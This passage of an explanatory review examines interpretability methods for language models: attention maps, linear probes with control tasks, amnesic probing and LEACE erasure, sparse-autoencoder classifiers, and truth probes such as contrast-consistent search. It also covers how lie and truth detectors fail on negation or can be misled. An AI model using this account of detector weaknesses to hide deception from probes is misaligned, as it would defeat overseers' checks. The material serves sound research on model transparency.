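| are | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 | |
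| dogs | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The attention weight of 0.44 between "dogs" and "Poodles" shows only where the head draws information from. The head moves the value vector, xⱼW, and the matrix W isn't used to compute the weights, so they don't show what the head moves. If W keeps only the fact that "Poodles" is plural, this head deals with grammatical number, even though the 0.44 might look like a link between a category and its members.

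The value vectors also affect how much each position contributes. Multiplying each position's weight by the length of its value vector gives 0.88 for "Poodles", 0.30 for "are" and 0.04 for the marker. So "are" contributes about seven times as much as the marker, even though it has roughly a seventh of the weight. Real models show the same mismatch. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found that tokens with low weights in GPT-2 can have much longer value vectors than tokens with high weights. Even a large contribution has no effect on the output if later layers don't use it.

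### Heads that match grammar

The best early evidence for reading attention maps came from grammar. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) studied the 144 heads of BERT, a model in which every position can draw on every other, including later ones. They treated each head as a ready-made classifier that predicted, for any word, the other word that received the most weight. They checked these predictions against Wall Street Journal sentences marked with grammatical relations, and compared each head with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance.

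| Relation | Best head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Verb and particle ("give up") | 99.1% | 91.4% |
| Noun modifying a noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The head for particles has the highest accuracy, but always picking the previous word would achieve most of it. The result for direct objects is more impressive when compared with guessing at a fixed distance. Another head picked out an earlier mention of the same person or thing 65% of the time, close to the 69% of a simple rule-based system. Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, also found heads that specialise in single relations and none that parses whole sentences much better than a trivial baseline.

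*Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) looked for relations of meaning between a word that evokes a situation and the words for its participants. It found two attention heads that gave such pairs extra weight, even after excluding pairs less than two tokens apart.

All of these studies had annotated sentences to check against. Without them, researchers tend to rely on pictures of a few maps, often hand-picked, which *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) warns against treating as definitive evidence. Deception is also hard to locate in an attention map. When a host lies that the last train has gone, the deception isn't a relation between any two words in the sentence, so researchers have no particular cell of the map to examine.

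### Do the weights explain a prediction?

A head could match grammar perfectly without the match affecting what the model does. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) asked whether attention weights explain predictions at all. They mostly used recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word, with one attention layer on top. One of these networks gave a film review a score of 0.01, clearly negative, and its attention map highlighted the word "waste". Jain and Wallace then found a very different set of weights that highlighted "was" instead and still gave a score of 0.01.

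They searched systematically for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed a classification by no more than 0.01. On their measure of difference, which runs from 0 to 0.69, the weights they found often came close to the maximum. The main exception was hospital notes about patients with diabetes, probably because a few words in those notes are enough to identify the diagnosis.

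Jain and Wallace also compared the weights with how sensitive the prediction was to each word. The average rank correlation ranged from −0.02 to 0.49 across their datasets, and from 0.50 to 0.79 when they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately. This contrast suggests to methodologists that the correlation is lower in the recurrent network because the list of numbers at each position includes information about neighbouring words, so the weight on a position can't be read as the weight on the word there.

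Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the weights separately for each text, whereas a real network has to compute them all with the same parameters. The average film review in the data had 179 tokens and the output was a single number, so many weightings could be expected to give the same answer. They also pointed out that on two news datasets the network did nearly as well with all weights equal, so changing the weights there could not show much. On one of these datasets, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned weights.

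For their own test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second network to copy the first one's predictions while using different weights. This worked on film reviews, where the two sets of weights differed by 0.615 on the same 0-to-0.69 scale and the second network's F1 score was 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. They then gave each set of weights to a simpler network that saw every word in isolation. It scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and only 0.700 with the second network's weights. The original weights were therefore higher on words that are informative on their own, unlike the second network's weights.

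The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that very different weights can support the same predictions, and that nobody should treat a map as the only true account of how a network reached its answer. Jain and Wallace accept that the network may be unlikely to produce the weights they found. A map can be a plausible guide to which words matter even if it doesn't faithfully record why the network gave its answer.

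Transformers have a mathematical version of this problem, because different attention weights can give the same output. Suppose the value vector at the second of three positions is exactly halfway between the other two. Then the weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give the same output as 0.5, 0 and 0.5. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved that such alternatives generally exist once a text is sufficiently longer than the head's dimension. BERT's heads have 64 dimensions, so a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 independent ways to shift the weights at a position without changing the head's output. The model computes one particular map, so the weights are not arbitrary, but some of the pattern a researcher sees in it may have no effect on the head's output.

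### Why uninformative tokens get so much weight

In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, Clark and colleagues found that over half of all attention went to the separator, a token that marks the end of a passage. Evenly spread attention would have given it about 1/64. In the head that links objects to verbs, words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator. Changing how much attention the separator received made little difference to BERT's output. They suggested that a head attends to the separator in order to do nothing when its function doesn't apply.

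*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured the length of each value vector after multiplying it by its attention weight. For BERT's separator token, larger weights went with shorter value vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two largely cancelled out. BERT also reduces the influence of common words by giving them short value vectors. The attention weights alone don't reveal this, because they are almost unrelated to how common a word is.

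In current left-to-right models, the first token usually has the separator's role. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that it sometimes receives 20% to 50% of all attention, even when it is a meaningless marker. Softmax makes the weights add up to one, so a head must distribute them even when no token is relevant. In the toy map, the query at "Poodles" is 0, so both tokens score 0, but the weights are still 0.50 and 0.50.

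The first token is a convenient place for the surplus because every later position can attend to it. Attention never mixes other tokens into it, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains, because it cannot draw on later tokens. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that these "attention sinks" are useful to the model, and a common view is that they limit how much information from different positions gets mixed together. However, *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that sinks carry structured information that affects the output.

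### "Labradoodle" and "dog"

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, wanted to use attention maps to study abstraction. Someone who knows what a dog is can guess a lot about a Labradoodle, and language models seem able to do the same. The researchers planned to look for this in the weights between the two words in a sentence. (The other half of their paper is about predicting the properties of words from embeddings, the vectors a model starts from.)

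Reading a map this way assumes that the activation at the position of "Labradoodle" still represents that word in later layers, and that large weights show where meaningful information flows. Abdelhalim and colleagues tested both assumptions. They compared the activation at each position with the token's original embedding and found that the similarity dropped substantially by the middle layers. They then shuffled the token embeddings, swapped positions or added noise to the attention scores, but the maps still looked linguistically structured. They concluded that attention maps cannot be treated as stable relations between words.

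This half of the paper does not report how far the similarity fell, how many sentences were involved, how strong the noise was, or what counted as "structured". Weak noise should leave a map looking much the same. Some heads also follow position and ignore the words. Clark and colleagues found four heads in BERT that put more than half their weight on the previous token and five that put more than half on the next. Such heads would produce much the same map for shuffled words, and that map could easily look grammatical, since picking the next word finds the noun that an adjective modifies 68.3% of the time. The experiment is a good reason not to trust a map just because it looks right. But it cannot show that the heads Clark and colleagues scored against annotated sentences would score just as well on shuffled ones, and it would be surprising if they did.

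Brunner and colleagues also studied token identity in BERT, with more encouraging results. They trained a mapping from the activations back to the input tokens and found that tokens remain largely identifiable, though less so with depth. They also estimated how much each input token contributed to each activation. The token at that position was usually the largest contributor, though its contribution shrank steadily with depth. Both papers can be right, because an activation can differ greatly from the original embedding and still contain enough information for a trained mapping to recover the word. The grammar results also suggest that positions keep their connection to words. The head that matched objects to verbs 86.8% of the time is in layer 8 of 12, and it could hardly have done so if the positions there no longer corresponded to words.

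In a model that predicts the next token, the activation at each position inevitably loses some information about the token there. After "New Orleans is in", for example, the activation at "in" has to end up favouring "Louisiana", so an attention weight on that position in a late layer may have little to do with the word "in".

Even a perfectly reliable attention map might not show whether a model uses an abstract concept. In "The Labradoodle barked", no attention weight can connect "Labradoodle" to "dog" because the word "dog" never appears. The model may still use the fact that a Labradoodle is a dog, which feed-forward layers could supply at the position of "Labradoodle" alone. When both words do appear, a large weight between them could reflect grammar, distance or how often the two words occur together.

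### Why a head attends where it does

Since 2025, several groups have tried to explain the scores instead of just reading the weights. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start by using sparse autoencoders to rewrite the residual stream at each position as a sum of features. Because a score is a product of something at position i and something at position j, it then splits into one term for each pair of features:

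sᵢⱼ = Σₘ Σₙ zₘ(i) zₙ(j) Bₘₙ + remaining terms

Here zₘ(i) is how active feature m is at position i, and Bₘₙ is a fixed number that the head's query and key matrices determine for features m and n. The remaining terms cover constants and whatever the features don't capture. A researcher can sort the terms by size to see which feature pairs account for a high score.

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, whether the colour of a banana is yellow. Some attention heads, which they call concordance heads, attended from the colour word to "banana" when the two matched. Others, called discordance heads, did so when the colour was red. Both would appear in an attention map as a strong link between a colour and "banana", although the first kind indicates a plausible statement and the second an implausible one. Suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the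 input to these heads changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

That is much better evidence about an abstract concept than a map provides. It shows that the model uses the heads, and that they work on at least two different kinds of statement. But the heads seem to detect whether two things in a text fit together, which can be true of a well-chosen lie.

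Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found a head in the same model that responds to a relation close to the one between "Labradoodle" and "dog". They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and claimed that all were in one country, when one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others, compared with the 20% expected by chance. So this head does respond to which cities belong to which country, but a large weight means that the city does *not* belong. A researcher who assumed that large weights connect members to their categories would have concluded that the foreign city was in the country.

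The same head illustrates the trouble with token identity. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from the start of "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" with a weight of 0.87. The map correctly showed where the head attended, but neither the map nor the word "a" explained why. Luger and colleagues traced the weight to an earlier head, which had copied Zambia-related features to the position of "a" from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

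Testing a head on one task can also give too narrow a view of it. Another head was known for measuring the width of lines of text, but Luger and colleagues found that it also joins the pieces of long words and the two tokens that make up a year. That description was still incomplete, because the head attends strongly for the years 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones. Neither the maps nor the feature pairs had shown this. A head known for picking answers to multiple-choice questions had no such questions among its strongest examples. It seems to find whatever content the model has marked as relevant, but the researchers could not describe this precisely enough to test it across the data.

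Other methods don't use a trained dictionary of features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds small sets of directions in which queries and keys have to align to produce a high attention score, including some for semantic categories. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) breaks scores down using the head's own matrices and finds that, in the small open model Pythia, it generally takes fewer terms to account for a score as training goes on.

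All of these methods explain scores more directly than weights. In the toy map, changing the start marker's key to raise its score would lower the weight on "Poodles" without changing the score for "Poodles". Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at competing positions, but they have no automatic way to find the positions that matter.

For abstract concepts, researchers also need to establish what the features themselves represent. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues traced its attention to a "correct answer" feature on the option "1945". They could change the answer by weakening that feature there and adding it to a wrong option. But they could not fully trace how the model had worked out which option to mark, because their features did not capture part of the computation. "Correct answer" is their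 label for the feature, and it needs the same checks as any other claim that a model represents a concept.

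## What does a successful layer probe prove?

Layer probes directly test what information a position contains, which attention maps don't show. Probes for truth and deception have a contested record, but they work the same way as probes for grammar.

### How to train a probe

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, used Wikipedia sentences that came with labels saying whether each subject and verb was singular or plural. They ran BERT on the sentences and recorded the activation h for the word of interest at one layer. They then fitted a logistic classifier:

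P(singular | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training adjusts the direction w and the number b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, while BERT's parameters stay fixed. The classifier gives a probability of 50% when w · h + b is 0 and 88% when it is 2.

The researcher then tests the classifier on sentences it did not see in training, compares its accuracy with that of always giving the most common label, and repeats the procedure at every layer. Lasri and colleagues hid the verb in sentences like "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies" and probed the position where it had been. The embedding there is the same for every hidden verb, so the probe could learn nothing from it. Accuracy rose steadily with depth, and by the middle layers the probe could tell almost perfectly whether the verb was singular or plural. Information about the subject must therefore have reached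 that position between the embedding and the middle layers. The probe can't have supplied the answer by itself, because the same kind of probe failed on the embedding.

### Random labels as a control

A flexible probe may learn the task itself, even when the activations only identify the current word. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can memorise in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever that word occurred, so "dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. Nothing about English helps predict these tags, so a probe has to memorise them. It can still predict tags in new sentences because they contain mostly the same words.

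Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear one on real tags and 21.6 points higher on random ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, since the probe could have identified each word and applied its usual tag. On a second task, linking each word to the word it depends on grammatically, a large probe was slightly more accurate with random links (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%).

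Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words.

That explanation is a reason not to treat selectivity as a property of the probe alone. The same linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags at one layer and 65.2% at the other, so the activations also affected the score. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a new kind of probe, which scored 74.5% on random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would have been the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" is sometimes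 a noun and sometimes a verb, but it always has the same tag in the control task, so the best possible solution is to memorise each word's tag.

A control is more useful when it targets the shortcut that a particular probe is likely to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching in an activation from the model's written-out reasoning would recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 28 points in one model and 26 in the other. (The score is the chance of ranking a successful activation above an unsuccessful one.)

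High selectivity can show that a probe has not simply memorised its answers, but not that it has found the right concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, therefore goes too far when it states that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the target property. Suppose someone trains a "promise" probe on the earlier corpus, in which nearly all promises come from contracts. A probe that learned to detect legal style instead would still do far better on the real labels than on random ones, because legal style is a real regularity, so its selectivity would be high.

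### Predicting the properties of words

Researchers also use a word's embedding to predict many properties at once, choosing properties that people associate with the word, such as a raven being a bird. If the predictions are good, they conclude that the embedding contains knowledge of those properties. Abdelhalim and colleagues tested this reasoning in the other half of their paper. *Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025) had already described the same experiments more fully.

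The study used BERT embeddings and three published datasets. The McRae norms list 2,526 properties for 541 nouns, and the Buchanan norms list properties for 4,436 words. For these two datasets, the score is the F1 of ten properties that a linear mapping picked for each word it had not been trained on. The Binder norms rate about 530 words on 62 scales, such as brightness, and the score is a rank correlation.

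The researchers then replaced the real properties with meaningless ones. In the "shuffled" version, each word kept its original number of properties, but the properties were random. In the "random numbers" version, the whole table was noise. To find the highest score the method could reach, they also predicted each table from itself.

| What the mapping predicts | McRae | Buchanan | Binder |
|---|---|---|---|
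| Real properties, from embeddings | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Real properties, from themselves (ceiling) | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Shuffled properties, from embeddings | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Shuffled properties, from themselves (ceiling) | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| Random numbers, from embeddings | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The McRae ceiling of 0.27 is surprisingly low, given that the method receives the answers as input. Herasimchyk and colleagues attribute this mainly to sparsity, since 67% of the properties belong to only one noun and so can't be learned from other nouns. But these properties account for only about 23% of the noun-property pairs. The mapping also has to pass everything through 25 intermediate dimensions, which presumably lowers the ceiling further. Whatever the cause, we can learn little from a score of 0.25 about how much the embeddings contain, because even perfect information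 would score only 0.27.

Abdelhalim and colleagues write that shuffled properties "reached nearly the same scores" as real ones, but their own table contradicts this. On the McRae norms, shuffled properties score 0.10, which is close to their own ceiling of 0.13 but less than half the 0.25 for real properties. If properties are assigned at random, a new word's embedding contains no clue to which ones it received, so the mapping can do little better than guess the same common properties for every word. The 0.10 probably measures how well such guessing works, and it doesn't show that embeddings can predict random facts about new words.

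In another test, the researchers replaced only the nouns' categories with false ones. A raven, for example, might be listed as a fruit, a musical instrument and a building instead of a bird, an animal and a scavenger. The score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23, which the researchers take as evidence that the method is insensitive to meaning. But nouns in the McRae norms have 13.4 properties on average, and the raven kept all its other properties. Because so many correct properties remained, the small drop is weak evidence about whether the embeddings contain categories.

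The Binder result is more damaging. Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced each rating with the difference in length between the word and the name of the scale, and the mapping still scored 0.71, against 0.74 for the real ratings. They suspect that rank correlation is at fault, since many scales end up tied. Measuring whether the predictions give each word the right ten nearest neighbours did separate the two, with scores of 0.56 for the real ratings and 0.30 for the length differences. They conclude that embeddings contain information about which words are similar, but that a mapping can't show which properties make them similar. This conclusion is reasonable, and it is another example of the specificity problem.

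All of these embeddings come from layer 0, before BERT has processed any context, so "bank" has the same embedding whether it means a riverbank or a financial institution. Herasimchyk and colleagues argue that the limits come mostly from the datasets and methods and would apply to any embeddings. That is plausible for these datasets. But a typical layer probe chooses between two labels with many examples of each, so its ceiling can be near 100% accuracy, and random labels for new texts give about 50%. The experiment is a good reason to measure ceilings and baselines, but it is weak evidence about whether the middle layers of a current model represent an abstract concept.

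### Removing what the probe found

None of these controls tests whether the model uses the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing the concept from BERT's last layer and measuring how well BERT could still predict words. They trained a linear probe and subtracted the part of each activation that lay along its direction:

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

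They then trained a new probe on what remained, removed its direction too, and continued until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94%.

| Concept | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
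| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase fairly well, but removing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy at predicting words. In this experiment, BERT's input included the words it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues masked those words, removing the information about phrase starts lowered accuracy only from 57.7% to 56.9%. They suggest that BERT may have used the information in earlier layers. If so, the result shows only that BERT's predictions hardly depend on it in the final layer.

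Across six linguistic properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much damage removing the property caused. Six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated in general, but the phrase result alone shows that a model doesn't necessarily use information that a probe can read.

Lasri and colleagues found that even for a single concept, the information a probe can read may differ from the information the model uses. One probe could read grammatical number from both nouns and verbs. Removing the information it found did little harm to BERT's choice between "goes" and "go" when applied at the hidden verb's position, but removing the information found by a probe trained only on hidden verbs did harm that choice. BERT encodes number in different directions for nouns and verbs, so a successful probe for "number" would have suggested a more unified representation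 than the model has.

Targeted removals are strong evidence that BERT uses grammatical number. Removing number information from the noun hurt verb agreement only up to layer 8, and removing it from the verb's position hurt only after layer 9, which is consistent with BERT moving the information from the noun to the verb. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) reports that pushing activations along BERT's number direction predictably changes its choice of verb form.

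### Better erasers

Elazar and colleagues' procedure can remove a lot of information from a model's activations. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated it for three properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. Erasing one of these, a set of 45 detailed parts of speech, took 765 projections, although the activations have only 768 numbers. Word prediction accuracy fell to 14.6%, but removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 4.9%. Random removal also lowered accuracy more for one of the other two properties, so for two of the three properties, the experiment gave no evidence that BERT uses them.

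A cleaner method relies on a theorem in *LEACE* (2023). No linear classifier can beat a constant guess if, and only if, the average activation is the same for every class. (This assumes the usual kinds of training loss.) An eraser therefore only has to make the averages equal. The LEACE method does so with the smallest possible average squared change:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P keeps only the part that correlates with the labels, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling.

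Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used LEACE to remove information about detailed parts of speech from BERT, which required removing only 45 directions. BERT's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 71.0%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 94.0%. When they gave the model the correct parts of speech as an extra input and retrained its last step, accuracy rose to 96.8%. This is good evidence that BERT uses information about parts of speech.

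The method changes so little else in the model that it can be used at every layer of a larger one. In LLaMA 7B, removing part-of-speech information from every layer raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. A less precise erasure method raised it to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 from ignoring context and guessing tokens by frequency. If the researchers had used only that method, they would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech. *LEACE* also reports that removing this information from BERT did the most damage at layer 11, although probes read it best in earlier layers, so the layer with the best probe is a poor guide to where the information matters most.

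Making a concept undetectable to linear classifiers does not erase it completely. Suppose an activation is a single number, which is −1 or +1 equally often for deceptive texts and 0 for honest ones. Both averages are 0, so LEACE would change nothing and a linear probe would fail. But checking whether the number is far from 0 would separate the texts perfectly, and a transformer's later layers could compute this. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes more generally that nonlinear classifiers may still recover a concept after linear erasure, and tests for it. So a model whose behaviour survives the erasure may still be using the concept in another form.

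### When removal damages a neighbouring concept

Removal can also produce the opposite error, in which a model seems to use a concept that it ignores. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first for a person's gender and the second for their profession, and the model predicts the profession from the second alone. In the training data gender and profession are correlated, so a gender probe learns the slanted direction w = (2, 1) when it should have learned (1, 0). For the activation h = (3, 1), w · h is 7 and w · w is 5, so removing the probe's direction gives

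h′ = (3, 1) − 1.4 × (2, 1) = (0.2, −0.4)

The second number has changed sign, so the model's prediction changes. A researcher would conclude that the model had been using gender.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can learn a direction that partly reflects a correlated concept, even when the target concept's own features would be enough for 100% accuracy. This happens because training favours a wide margin between the two classes, and using the correlated concept can widen that margin for the examples closest to the boundary between them.

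They also tested this on real text. The classifier had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept to remove was the presence of negation words such as "never". They trained the classifier only on examples that were alike in whether they contained negation words, so it could not have learned to rely on them. They then applied Elazar and colleagues' removal procedure. If negation and contradiction were uncorrelated in the probe's training data, the classifier still worked afterward. At every level of correlation they tried, continued removal eventually reduced it to guessing. Classifiers for two sets of tweets fell below 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

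Their experiments predate LEACE, but LEACE has the same problem, because it removes whatever distinguishes the averages of the two labelled groups. If most promises in the sample come from contracts, those averages also differ in legal style, and LEACE will remove some of that too. Removing random directions instead does not control for this, because it is unlikely to damage legal style as much.

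*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes scoring an intervention on both kinds of error. Let C measure how completely it changes the target concept and S how well it leaves other concepts alone, each from 0 to 1. Its reliability is

R = 2CS / (C + S)

An intervention that does nothing has S = 1 but C = 0, so R = 0. To calculate S, a researcher has to name and measure the other concepts, which is feasible for grammatical number but much harder for deception.

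### Probes as detectors

A successful probe is still a useful first result because, as Lasri and colleagues point out, a model can't use information at a layer where that information is absent. With suitable controls, a probe can show which layers contain the information in a simple form. A failed linear probe is less informative, because the concept may be present in a nonlinear form.

A probe can be useful even if the model does not use the information it detects. A detector that warns when a conversation turns to weapons, for example, mainly needs to work on new conversations. Ordinary probes and sparse autoencoders can be compared directly on how well they generalise in this way. An autoencoder's features are supposed to correspond to meaningful concepts, so one might expect a classifier built from a few of them to need less data and generalise better.

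Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mostly using Gemma-2-9B. The tasks ranged from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they trained a logistic classifier on the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between the two classes, and compared it with simple methods, such as logistic regression, applied directly to the activations. The autoencoder classifiers did better on only 2.2% of the tasks. They had no overall advantage when training examples were few, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

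They did not generalise better either. On eight tasks with altered test data, such as translated text, logistic regression usually did better. One feature seemed to detect the phrase "living room" very well in English, where it ranked a sentence with the phrase above one without it 99% of the time. In French it did so 64% of the time, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

An earlier Anthropic study had reported a small advantage for autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced it by letting the autoencoder classifiers use every token in the text while the simple probes saw only the last one. The autoencoders' share of wins rose to 19.6%, then fell to 8.7% once the simple probes could use every token too. These results cover the autoencoders available in early 2025. Among these, newer designs did slightly better than older ones, but the difference was small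 enough to be noise.

Features did help in one case. On a well-known set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one feature often did not match the labels, and many of the mismatched sentences turned out to be mislabelled. On these sentences the feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels, perhaps because the autoencoder learned the feature without labels. However, logistic regression could also reveal that the labels were wrong.

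Features are also easier to inspect, since many already have descriptions and lists of examples. Kantamneni and colleagues found that one feature, which separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with a score of 82%, responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT's texts more often ended with a full stop, and human texts more often ended with a space. When they ran the logistic probe over other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

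## What has been established about truth, deception and emotion?

Truth, deception and emotion are the higher-order concepts researchers have looked for most often inside language models. Reliable labels are easiest to get for simple facts and emotions in stories, and hardest to get for a model's own lies.

### A search for truth without labels

Researchers can't always get correct labels even for truth, because people don't know the answers to some questions and are wrong about others. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore tried to find truth in a model's activations without labels. They relied on the logical fact that "Yes" and "No" cannot both be correct answers to a clear question, so the probabilities that each is true should add up to one.

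Their method, contrast-consistent search, writes every question out twice, once with each answer ("Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No"), and records the model's activation for both texts. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word. To remove it, the method subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the first group and the average "No" activation from the second. A linear probe then turns each activation into a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training looks for the probe with the smallest average value of

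L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also meet this condition, so the second term penalises uncertain outputs. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Minimising the loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe using whichever reading was more accurate.

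Across five models and ten datasets, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to induce more wrong answers. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The method's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%, so it may have been detecting knowledge inside the model rather than the answer the model was about to output.

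Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not favour truth over other properties. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe has a loss of exactly zero if it outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with that property and the reverse for all others. A linear probe can't compute every such property, so what training finds depends on which properties are prominent in the activations.

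Farquhar and colleagues tested what contrast-consistent search detects by adding a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of prompts about film reviews and giving them to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The method then did no better than chance at identifying whether a review was positive, and many of its probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion ("Alice thinks it is positive"), the probes predicted Alice's opinion, though Farquhar and colleagues concede that these probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice.

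A third experiment avoids that problem. The prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic and always mislabeling those about companies because she dislikes capitalism. For a new text about a company, almost half the probes gave Alice's answer, and these differed from the other probes only in their random starting values. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct topic.

Probes trained with labels kept working in all these experiments, so the truth was still readable and it was the search method that failed. But the argument behind the experiments applies to later methods too. Representing what different groups believe would help a model predict internet text. A character's beliefs are as logically consistent as the truth, so adding more rules of logic to the loss would not separate the model's beliefs from those of the characters or groups it represents.

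### The trouble with "not"

Probes trained with labels have a different weakness. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a published truth probe, a small neural network, on the 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. They trained it on true and false statements about several subjects, then tested it first on a subject it had not seen and then on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges cover three late layers.

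| Test statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated, no negations in training | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated, after training on the plain versions and on negations from the other subject | 53–60% | 57–63% |

About half the negated statements were true, so an accuracy of 37% is worse than guessing. The probe must have responded to something that stays the same when "not" is added to a sentence. One candidate is the association between words such as "Beijing" and "China", which appear together in both the true sentence "Beijing is in China" and the false sentence "Beijing is not in China".

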